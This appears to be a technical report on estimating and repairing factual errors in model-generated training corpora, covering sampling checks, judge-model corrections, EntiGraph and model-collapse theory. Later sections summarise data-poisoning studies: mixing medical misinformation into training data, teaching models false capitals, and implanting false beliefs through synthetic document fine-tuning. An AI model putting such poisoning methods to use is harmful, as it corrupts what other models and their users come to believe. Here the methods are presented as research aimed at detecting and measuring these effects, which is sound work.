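If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, an article with 80 claims has a 45% chance (0.99^80) of being free of errors. About 55,000 of 100,000 such articles would contain at least one error. If errors cluster, fewer articles are affected but each has more errors, so two corpora with the same error rate can need very different repairs.

Rare but serious failures are hard to find by sampling. Suppose one article in 1,000 describes the wrong person or thing, for a total of 100 in the corpus. A checker who reads 50 random articles has only about a 5% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to read about 3,000 articles, and would also have to recognise the mistake. If half the claims in these faulty articles are false, the articles add only 0.05 percentage points to the corpus's error rate, so even an accurate estimate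 of that rate would not reveal them.

### When a judge model does the checking

A developer could instead have a judge model check all 8 million claims. This would remove the sampling error, but not the judge's own mistakes. Let s be the share of false claims that the judge flags and f the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. If the true error rate is p, the measured rate r is:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

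Suppose 1% of 8 million claims are false, and the judge flags 80% of the false claims and 4% of the true ones. The measured error rate is 0.8% + 3.96%, or 4.76%. Of the roughly 381,000 flagged claims, about 317,000 (83%) are false alarms, because there are 99 true claims for every false one. The judge also misses 16,000 false claims.

Rearranging the equation gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and has long been used for diagnostic tests:

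p = (r − f) / (s − f)

The corrected error rate here is (4.76% − 4%) / (80% − 4%), or 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for judge models, with s and f estimated from claims that people have also checked. They show that the direction of a judge's bias depends on the true error rate. This judge overstates error rates below about 17% and understates those above it.

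When errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the judge's false-alarm rate. If that rate were 3% instead of 4%, the same measured rate would imply that 2.3% of claims were false. If it were 5%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. A test with eight false alarms on 200 true claims can't distinguish these cases, since its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty in s and f in their confidence interval. They also calculate how to divide the human checks between true and false claims. For this judge, about nine-tenths should go to true claims, because the false-alarm rate matters most.

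A judge's error rates may also change with the model whose text it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality as s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Using the same correction for both models can reverse which of them appears more accurate, so a developer should test the judge separately on each model's articles.

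### LLMpedia's 1.2%

Errors that the judge misses can affect the false rate more than its false alarms do. If the judge should have refuted 2% of the claims that it marked as supported in *LLMPEDIA*'s random sample, another 1.4% of all claims would be false, and the false rate would rise from 1.2% to about 2.6%. At the error rate that the human annotator found among "refuted" verdicts, false alarms account for about 0.2 percentage points of the original 1.2%.

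The annotator rejected four of 33 "supported" verdicts, which gives a 95% interval of 3% to 28% for the judge's error rate on such claims. This interval doesn't measure how often the judge accepted false claims, because some of the four may have been unverifiable rather than false. Even if all 33 verdicts had been correct, the error rate could still have been almost 9%. To show that fewer than 2% of "supported" verdicts were given to false claims, the annotator would have had to check about 150 of them and find no false claims.

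### The EntiGraph check

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a real check of nearly the same size as the one in the running example. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method for expanding a small set of documents into a large training corpus. EntiGraph lists the people, things and ideas in a document, then has a model write about how pairs and triplets of them are related. Yang used it with GPT-4 Turbo to expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million.

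The EntiGraph paper checked a random sample of 150 sentences from its corpus. It first labelled each sentence as subjective or factual, then compared the factual ones with the source document. It classed 53.2% as subjective, because the prompts often led the model to interpret abstract ideas. It found support for 94.4% of the factual sentences, with a 95% interval of 88.9% to 98.6%.

The published percentages fit a sample of 154 sentences (82 subjective, 68 supported and four unsupported) slightly better than a sample of 150. The factuality result therefore depends on about 72 sentences. Even if all 72 had been supported, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 4%. With four unsupported, an exact calculation puts the error rate between 1.5% and 13.6%, an interval a little wider than the published one. Yang used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling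 the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100.

If sentences average 25 tokens, the corpus has about 8.5 million factual sentences, and between 130,000 and 1.2 million of them are unsupported. The check can rule out an error rate of 20%, but it can't distinguish 2% from 10%. Drawing sentences from the whole corpus avoided the clustering problem, but the researchers would have needed to draw about 320 sentences to get 150 factual ones.

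The error rate also depends on which sentences are labeled subjective rather than factual. If four of the 82 sentences labeled subjective were really unsupported factual claims, the rate would rise from 5.6% to 10.5%. The people who assigned these labels had developed the method, and Yang reports no second set of labels from outsiders.

The result is also hard to apply to research models. EntiGraph's model was given the source document, and the checkers knew which document to consult. They tested whether a sentence agreed with that document, not whether it was true. Someone checking an article on Ardley would first have to find the right sources.

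### Choosing what to check

The easiest way to improve a spot check is to spread the claims over more articles. Three claims from each of 50 articles, with a correlation of 0.2 within articles, give as much information as about 107 independent claims instead of 39, and reduce the bound from 7% to 2.8%. One claim from each of 150 articles would lower the bound further, but the checker would have to learn about a new subject for every claim.

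*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a sampling method from work on large databases of facts. The auditor draws groups of facts, with larger groups more likely to be chosen, and then checks a limited number of facts from each. For a generated corpus, each group would be an article. If finding an article's sources takes 30 minutes, checking each claim takes another five, and errors within an article have a correlation of 0.2, then checking about five claims per article takes the least time for a given precision.

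A developer can also oversample the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose a fifth of the claims are about obscure subjects and have an error rate of 4%, while the rest have a rate of 0.25%, so the overall rate is 1%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 claims about obscure subjects. Splitting the sample evenly between the two groups is close to the most precise design, and reduces the variance of the estimated overall rate by 37% compared with the simple random sample.

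Checkers must then weight each group's error rate by its share of the corpus. If obscure claims make up 20% of the corpus, and checkers find 20 errors among the 500 obscure claims and one among the 500 others, the raw rate is 2.1%, but the estimate for the corpus is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.96%. The same method works for risky types of claim, such as dates, causes and statements about identity. Some low-risk claims must stay in the sample, because the corpus estimate needs their error rate too.

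These designs reduce the amount of checking needed for a precise estimate, but it is still large. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which deals with harmful posts on online platforms, sets the goal of estimating a rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% probability. For a 1% error rate, that means an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%, which would require checking about 9,500 randomly drawn claims, or 6,000 with the even split. At the 25 minutes per claim that DeepFact needed, checking 6,000 claims would take 2,500 hours.

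### Planting known errors

A developer can measure how many errors checkers miss by planting known errors among the claims, as Huang and colleagues did in DeepFact. If checkers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they found no errors in a sample of 150 claims, the upper bound on the error rate then rises from 2% to between 2.8% and 4%. Planting errors is much easier than finding real ones, because at a 1% error rate a developer would have to check about 10,000 claims to collect 100 errors.

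Planted errors have to resemble real ones. An altered date tests whether a checker opens the source, but not whether the checker would notice that an article has merged two people. To test that, the developer would have to plant whole articles with the wrong subject. Checkers may also become more alert if a large share of the claims are false, which would make the detection rate look too high.

Planted errors can also be used to test a judge model. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the test set has a much higher error rate than the corpus. This assumes that the judge detects planted errors as often as real ones.

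### Combining judge verdicts with human checks

Prediction-powered inference combines many judge verdicts with a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. People check a random sample of the claims that the judge has graded, and the difference between their error rate and the judge's on that sample becomes the correction:

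estimate = judge's rate on all claims + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 4.76% of the whole corpus. In a random sample of 1,000 claims, it flags 48, and people who check all 1,000 find 10 false. The estimated error rate for the corpus is 4.76% + (1.0% − 4.8%), or 0.96%. The developer doesn't need to know s or f, but the sample must have the same mix of true and false claims as the corpus. Planted errors would therefore distort the result unless the developer left them out.

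A newer version, PPI++, multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, the weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human checks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table applies their formulas to a 1% error rate, assuming that people check a random sample and the judge grades the whole corpus. The first judge is the one from the earlier example. The second catches 90% of false claims and flags only 0.2% of true ones.

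| Method | Variance with the first judge | Variance with the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 1 | 1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.9 | 0.36 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.1 | 0.30 |
| PPI++ | 0.87 | 0.26 |

The developer would do better to ignore the first judge's verdicts than to use either of the simpler corrections, and even PPI++ gains only 13%. With the second judge, PPI++ makes 200 human checks as informative as about 750. Most of the improvement comes from the second judge's lower false-alarm rate, since a judge can't help much unless that rate is well below the error rate. Similarly, under Lee and colleagues' condition for beating human checks, a judge that is equally accurate on true and false claims must be right more than 98% of the time when the error rate is 2%.

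Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human verdicts is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The first judge scores 0.13 and the second 0.74. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but a check for rare errors needs far more. If 1% of claims are false, 86% of samples of 15 claims would contain no false claim, so they could not show whether the judge can detect one.

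### Why a sample can't certify an article

All these methods estimate an average over the corpus. If a developer establishes that 1% of claims are false, a reader who opens the article on Ardley doesn't know whether it is one of the 45% without errors. The article's error rate may also differ from the average, since errors are probably more common in articles on obscure subjects.

Checking part of an article helps only a little. If one of its 80 claims is false, a checker who examines ten at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Certifying the article as error-free would require checking every claim with a method that misses nothing. Suppose 1% of the claims in 100,000 such articles are false, and the errors are independent. If people checked every claim and corrected 60% of the errors, about 27,000 articles would still contain at least one.

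## Experiments that train models on generated documents

Checking can't remove every error from a large generated corpus, so developers also need to know what a model learns from articles that still contain errors. Researchers have tested this mainly with other kinds of generated text, including essays about a known document, short articles about invented creatures, rewritten web pages and single false sentences. The essays are the most similar to a research model's articles, although they weren't written as reference text with citations.

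### Many texts from one source

Language models learn a fact poorly when their training data states it in only one form. Training on "A is B" often fails to teach a model that B is A (the reversal curse), and a model may need thousands of examples to learn a fact reliably. EntiGraph gets around this by generating varied training text. It prompts a model with the same source many times, each time asking it to relate a pair or triplet of entities from that source.

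If the entities were the eight fields in the clockmaker Thomas Ardley's record, they would form 28 pairs and 56 triplets, enough for 84 texts. One text might connect his master with the town where he worked. Another might include the inference that he was about 33 when he made his clock.

Yang continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B, Meta's 2024 model, on the EntiGraph corpus. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the 265 articles and books without access to those texts. Its score rose from 39.5% before the added training to 56.2% after it. GPT-4, also without access to the texts, scored 51.3%, and guessing would score 25%. Training on the original texts alone made Llama 3 8B slightly worse, and training on simple paraphrases of them helped much less than training on the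 EntiGraph corpus.

Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, as *Synthetic continued pretraining* first reported, so each doubling of the corpus added about the same number of points. Yang explains this with a simplified picture of learning. The source states a share p of all possible relations between its entities. Each new text picks two entities at random and, if a chain of stated relations connects them, writes out the connection. The trained model knows only the relations that some text has stated. After t texts, the share it knows is roughly

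p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

C depends on how many pairs the chains can reach, μ(k) is the share of those pairs in group k, and a_k is the chance that one new text covers a given pair in that group. Early texts nearly always add something new, while later ones mostly repeat what the model has already learned. Scores should therefore grow linearly at first, then logarithmically, and finally level off. The measured scores fit this curve and were still rising at 455 million tokens.

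A record with eight fields implies few relations, so it would reach its limit much sooner than a book. A research model can raise the limit by finding more sources, but it may also add claims about the wrong man.

Yang repeated the EntiGraph experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the writer to test whether Llama had learned from GPT-4's general knowledge and not from the books. This writer was about as capable as the model being trained. Accuracy was lower at every corpus size but rose at the same rate, and after 334 million tokens the trained model scored higher than GPT-4 did without the books. A strong generator evidently helps, but most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the variety of the texts.

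The method also improved accuracy on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, but by less, from 48.3% to 53.9%. The benefit is small for a model that can search. When both models could retrieve passages, the original Llama model scored 60.4% on the book questions and the EntiGraph-trained model scored 62.6%.

### Facts stated once and facts stated often

The invented Geminon creatures in *CONTINUOUSBENCH* allow a cleaner test, because facts about them could not have been in any model's earlier training data. Liu and colleagues trained small Gemma 3 models from Google on about 200,000 of the generated articles and tested them with short questions about the creatures. They then had a copy of the trained model write new articles and trained a fresh model on those. The table gives the share of questions that the 4-billion-parameter version answered correctly.

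| Training text | Facts in about 200 articles | Facts in one article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| The generated articles | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| New articles by a model trained on the first set | 92.5% | 2.1% |

A corpus with one article for each record resembles the right-hand column. A model of this size will probably not learn that Ardley came from Ludlow if only one article includes it. The same is true of most one-off errors, such as the false claim that he went bankrupt. A developer who wants the model to learn about Ardley could generate a hundred varied texts about him, but if they all draw on the same faulty article, many will repeat the false claim.

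Retraining on the new articles hardly affected the model's knowledge of repeated facts, but it removed most of the little the model had learned about facts stated once. Theories of model collapse predict such losses over several generations.

The 5% figure is not a general limit, because larger models can learn from fewer repetitions and the figure comes from short articles in an artificial world. Liu and colleagues ran a parallel test on real news events, each covered by at least 200 articles. The larger model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 70.4%, a smaller improvement than for Geminon.

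The experiments mainly tested methods that protect private data by adding noise during training. With strong protection, the generated Geminon articles still resembled the originals, scoring 0.73 on a similarity measure compared with 0.83 without protection. But a model trained on them answered only 3.9% of the questions correctly, down from 92.5%. A developer who judged the articles by their general resemblance to good ones would have missed the loss of nearly all the facts.

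### Rewritten and textbook-style text in pretraining

Developers also add generated text to pretraining data to improve a model generally, whether or not it remembers particular facts. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to find out when this works. The largest had 3 billion parameters, and the longest training runs used 200 billion tokens. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

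One study compared unfiltered web pages with three kinds of text generated by a small Mistral model. The model rewrote web pages in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's, turned them into questions and answers, and wrote textbook-style chapters. For the chapters, it received only topics or outlines derived from web pages.

| Generated text | Result when used alone | Best share when mixed with web pages |
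|---|---|---|
| Clear rewrites | About the same as web pages | About 30% at all scales |
| Questions and answers | About the same as web pages | From about 50% in small runs to 30% in large ones |
| Textbook style | Clearly worse than web pages | Often below 5% in small runs, more in large ones |

Kang and colleagues found that, in large runs, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Models trained on one-third textbook-style text overtook those trained on plain web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two-thirds textbook-style text stayed behind. Extrapolating from their results, Kang and colleagues expect generated text to help less as models grow, though it helps more as training data grows.

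An article by a research model most resembles the clear rewrites, because most of its content comes from documents that the model has read. In the invented example, 58 of the 80 claims about Ardley came from the record or a retrieved source. The other 22, which the model recalled or inferred, are more like textbook-style text, as is an encyclopedia written entirely from memory, such as *LLMPEDIA*. The match with the rewrites is imperfect because they covered the whole range of the web, while an encyclopedia has only one kind of writing.

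The comparison probably overstates the benefit of generated text, because developers usually filter their web pages first, and filtered pages would leave less to improve. Loss is also a poor measure of factual accuracy. When Kang and colleagues varied the size of the generator, text from a model with 8 billion parameters trained better models than text from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter generator gave no further gain and produced less useful rewrites. The largest generator may still have made fewer factual errors, but that difference would hardly affect the average loss.

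### False statements in training text

Several recent experiments deliberately added false text to training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a note from the US health research agency AHRQ, summarises one by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. They had a model write medical misinformation and mixed it into the Pile, a public training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours.

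*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued training four Qwen models on short statements about 52 facts, such as the name of the object hockey players hit, and varied the share of false statements. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) taught eight models false capitals with sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". It also trained a model on Facebook posts that misreported arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires.

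| False text | Dose | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about vaccines (Futurism) | 2,000 articles, 0.001% of all tokens | 4.8% more harmful content |
| Short statements (Churina and colleagues) | 10% of statements false | False answer to 5–9% of questions |
| Short statements | 50% false | False answer to 27–33% |
| Short statements | 90% or 100% false | False answer to more than 55% |
| False capitals (Tian and Rizoiu) | 1,000 sentences for each false capital | False capital preferred in 95.8–100% of direct tests |
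| Bushfire posts (Tian and Rizoiu) | 100 passages, 1.76% of tokens | Arson arrests asserted in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text |

The 0.001% in the vaccine experiment can't serve as a safety threshold for a generated corpus, because the false articles all concerned one subject and so made up a much larger share of the training text about vaccines than of the whole dataset. In Churina and colleagues' data, nine true statements for every false one kept the false answer rare. The article about Ardley may be the only text about him, so there may be no true statements elsewhere to counter its errors. But it states each error only once or twice, and a model would seldom learn an error from that.

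Churina and colleagues found larger shifts on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, even though the models must have read the common facts many times before. The largest of the four models, with 7 billion parameters, gave the false answer most often. Tian and Rizoiu's models had between 0.5 and 48 billion parameters, and all of them learned the false capitals. The leading models of 2026 are much larger than most of these, and none of the experiments shows how they would respond.

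A direct question was also a poor test of what false training had changed. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight city cards. When the models had trained on 1,000 false sentences per fact, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than when they had trained on matching true sentences. Its accuracy fell by up to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers could lead it to choose a third city.

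At half the dose, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Although these cases seemed unharmed, they accounted for 26 of the 63 correct choices that switched to the false capital in one model and 12 of 18 in the other. Later training on true sentences restored the direct answers but did not fully correct the choices.

The training text in the bushfire experiment is closer to encyclopedic prose, since real posts combine several claims. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. In the Facebook posts, this became more than 180 arrests for arson. Models trained on the posts often didn't retain the number but repeated the story, even when the questions didn't mention arson. When Tian and Rizoiu used the correct count of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests, models still reported arson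 arrests. An audit that checks only names, dates and numbers would miss that wording.

Standard benchmarks revealed little of this damage. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the *Nature Medicine* researchers work, reports that popular medical benchmarks did not distinguish the models trained on misinformation. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, training on false capitals lowered a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.4 points. Training on true capitals lowered it by 0.3 points less, a difference well within chance. Most of the loss came from further training on a narrow set of sentences, whether or not they were true.

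The medical researchers also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. To judge the filter, a developer would also need to know its false-alarm rate. For provincial clockmakers, the only database to compare with may be the one that supplied the records.

### Implanted beliefs and hallucination

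Safety researchers sometimes want a model to treat a false claim as true, for example to study how it behaves when it mistakes a test for real use. They use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one model writes thousands of news reports, textbook passages and other documents that present the claim as fact, and another model trains on them. These documents resemble generated articles more closely than single false sentences do, because they surround the claim with plausible detail.

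*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) summarises a 2025 comparison by Slocum and colleagues. Of the methods compared, only training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that a model applied in new situations, defended when challenged and represented internally like real knowledge. Stating a false fact in the prompt did not do this.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of 25 facts, using 10,000 documents per fact. They tested each copy on tasks that depended indirectly on its fact, such as debugging code. A corpus would contain far fewer documents about Ardley, but 10,000 is more realistic for a general misconception that a generator repeats in every article on a subject.

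They also trained a single model on many false facts, with 200 to 500 documents about each fact and a labelled statement of the fact before every document. They then gave the model new false facts under the same label. It treated such a fact as its own knowledge on 9% of simple questions before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned to generally treat statements under the label as true, including new ones. A corpus that prints each database record above its article has a similar layout and might teach a model to treat any record in that position as true, although nobody has tested this.

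The copies trained on a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river made up for the test. Their scores on three standard benchmarks did not change measurably. The model trained with labelled facts kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, perhaps partly because its training included true facts and ordinary questions.

Researchers reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it hallucinate more. The later experiments suggest that unfamiliarity is only part of the problem. Gemma learned hundreds of invented facts almost perfectly when enough articles repeated them. Variety seems to matter too. When Yang asked models for longer summaries of the books from memory, the model trained on the original books added mostly false claims, while the EntiGraph-trained model added mainly true and important ones.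 A corpus with a single article about each obscure subject provides neither repetition nor variety, so it may be riskier to train on, but none of these experiments measured hallucination after training on such a corpus.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose ten documents give the year of Ardley's death. Five give the correct year, 1858, and the other five each give a different wrong year. A model that reproduces these frequencies assigns 1858 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 10%. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will be right. If the five faulty documents all give 1868 instead, the two years are equally likely, and this method no longer reliably produces the correct year.

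Whether models favour the truth beyond this effect is harder to establish. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability against every error that could have occurred:

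share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. When one false rule produced all the errors of a type, the same model scored 48.8%, about what frequency alone would give. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case.

The preference looks much stronger when the correct solution is compared with only one wrong one. On that test, the 86-million-parameter model chose correctly 87.4% of the time, largely because the probability of a wrong answer was split among many forms. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier argument that had relied on such comparisons. Whatever its cause, the split still helps a user who asks for one answer.

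The problem also appeared in larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. Their share of correct answers fell from about 55% to 43% when the choice of error followed a pattern that the model could learn. The consistency of the errors doesn't fully explain the problem, since the models partly resisted one false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. The experiments also used short, artificial problems in which true and false answers appeared equally often, which is rarely the case in an encyclopedia.

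Generated corpora contain both one-off and systematic errors. Mistaking a maltster for Ardley is a one-off error, and if the corpus has only one article about him, no other article can counteract it. A systematic error might occur if the generator has wrongly learned that English longcase clocks of the 1820s usually had brass dials. If it repeats this in 1,000 articles about clockmakers, the student model is trained on the false statement 1,000 times, the same number of repetitions that taught Tian and Rizoiu's models the false capitals.

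With 80 claims per article, that one misconception gives the 1,000 articles an error rate of 1.25%. A corpus with one unrelated error in each article has the same rate, and a spot check would not distinguish the two unless someone compared the errors. A model would probably learn the false statement about dials but forget most of the unrelated errors. When a checker finds a false claim, the developer should search the whole corpus for similar claims before deciding how serious it is. Writing the articles with several different models might also keep some errors from repeating across the corpus, but models trained on many of the same web pages can share misconceptions.

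### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, described by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. The researchers told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed everything except numbers from the output and trained a student on the rest. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

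The original experiments found this effect when the teacher and the student shared a base model, so both started from the same trained weights. A small change that helps such a student imitate the teacher's numbers can also bring its other behaviour closer to the teacher's. A student that starts from different weights does not have the same connections between numbers and cats.

Even with a shared base, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in models with public weights. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The trait passed on only when the size of the addition, called its rank, was neither too small nor too large. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead.

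The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no opening instructions. Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover every case, because they could not examine the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably. OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes those models.

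A developer who pretrains a new model on another company's generated articles has little reason to worry about this route, because the base models differ and training changes all the weights. The risk is greater for a company that has one of its models write a corpus and then uses LoRA to train another copy of that model on it, though Nief and colleagues worked with numbers, not articles. In either case, a student can also learn a generator's tendencies from the content of the articles. If the biographies consistently praise one party's politicians, as some of Grokipedia's appear to, the student can learn that slant whatever its base model.

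## What theory predicts when models train on model output repeatedly

In the Geminon experiment, a single round of retraining caused the loss of rare facts. Theories of model collapse describe how such losses add up over many rounds. Nobody seems to have studied an encyclopedia over many generations of research models, so the predictions come mainly from simple statistical models and small experiments.

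### The simplest case

Suppose the data are numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The "model" is another bell curve, fitted by calculating the mean x̄ and the variance of n of these numbers. Each later generation is fitted to n new numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. It tends to be too small, because x̄ lies closer to the middle of the sample than μ does:

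average of (xᵢ − x̄)² = average of (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On the right, the first term has an expected value of σ² and the second σ²/n. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, and after t rounds it is

σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples per round, an average of about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. A few runs in which the variance grew by chance raise this average, and half of all runs keep less than about 13%.

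Statisticians usually estimate variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which stops the expected variance from shrinking. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still falls to zero in the long run, with probability 1, if every generation trains on the same number of samples from the previous one. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original variance.

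The mean drifts as well. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that if the variance is fixed at 1, each round of n samples adds 1/n to the expected squared error of the mean. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the estimate is typically off by one standard deviation, compared with a tenth of one after the first round. If the sample size starts at n and doubles every round, the expected squared error never exceeds 2/n. Repeated training on purely generated data can therefore avoid collapse, but only if the sample size grows rapidly.

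### Why rare facts disappear first

Facts in a corpus can be lost by chance in the same way. Suppose k articles state a fact, and an ideal model writes a new corpus of the same size in which each fact is as likely to appear in any given article as before. The number of new articles that state the fact will vary around k, and the chance that none does is about e^(−k). A fact that disappears can't return unless somebody adds it from an outside source.

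| Articles stating the fact at the start | Chance that it is gone after one round | Chance that it is gone after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Most facts that start in a single article disappear, but the average number of copies per fact doesn't change, so one that survives ten rounds will by then be in about six articles on average. The same is true of errors, so most one-off mistakes about the clockmaker Thomas Ardley would vanish, but a few would spread.

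Real models lose rare facts faster than this ideal one. They often fail to learn a fact they saw only once, and developers usually set them to favour likely words when generating text. Xie and Hu explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that these settings remove rare material from the generated text before the next model trains on it. The text may still read well after facts are lost, a pattern *SynthSentry* (2026) calls a "fluency-versus-facts divergence".

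### Replacing data and accumulating it

Shumailov and colleagues also tested full replacement on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue short passages, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the continuation of a passage about medieval church towers was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

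The average result was less dramatic. The models' perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text each round. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and may have sped up the loss of unusual ones.

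Keeping all the old data changes the mathematics. In the bell-curve example, the new samples in round t are only 1/t of the accumulated data, so their random error moves the estimate of the mean only 1/t as far. The expected squared error is then

(1/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds of 100 samples each, the mean is typically off by 0.13 standard deviations instead of 1, even though real data make up only 1% of the total by then.

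Similar results hold in other simple models. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that the error in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, grows without limit when new data replace old data but levels off when new data are added to the old data. When data accumulate this way, a fitted bell curve also permanently keeps some of its variance.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the analysis to maximum likelihood estimation in general, which chooses the model that makes the training data most probable. The training set starts with n real samples, and each round adds n generated ones. If n is large enough, the error stays below a constant times √(log(d)/n) with high probability, where d is the number of parameters. This bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and the n required grows only roughly as a power of the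 logarithm of that number. The main conditions are that a small change in the parameters changes the model's probabilities only slightly, that every version of the model allows the same set of outcomes, and that the data carry information about every parameter.

Barzilai and Shamir also construct models that collapse despite accumulation. In one, the real data all lie between 0 and 1, and the first fitted model is almost perfect, but it gives numbers between 2 and 3 a tiny probability, about 1/(4n). The chance that one of the n generated samples lands there is roughly one in five. If one does, the second model can fit that sample extremely well with a narrow spike. But in this family of models, a narrow spike requires a setting that also distorts the rest of the distribution, putting too much probability between 2 and 3 and in the lower part of the range from 0 to 1. The second model is then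 badly wrong, even though all the real data are still in its training set.

Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that the construction is artificial, and they expect neural networks to meet their conditions at least approximately. A language model that seldom learns a fact from one article is also unlikely to change much because of one stray sentence. But the example disproves the claim that keeping the original data is always enough.

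### The claim about tiny synthetic shares

In a much-repeated result called strong model collapse, Dohmatob and colleagues report that even a very small share of synthetic data does harm. According to Ott's summary, a share as low as 0.1% can halt further improvement. Barzilai and Shamir point out that the result is for linear regression with a single round of training, where some of the answers come from a different and worse rule. It therefore doesn't cover repeated training on model output.

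In a simplified version of the result, a share ε of the answers come from a rule that is off by b, and a model fitted to all the answers ends up off by εb. If the share is 0.1%, the model is off by a thousandth of b. More data with the same mixture can't remove this error, so the model eventually stops improving, though its error may be very low by then.

The result depends on errors being biased in the same direction, so it applies more to systematic errors, such as a repeated false statement that longcase clocks had brass dials, than to unrelated mistakes.

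### How outside evidence changes the loop

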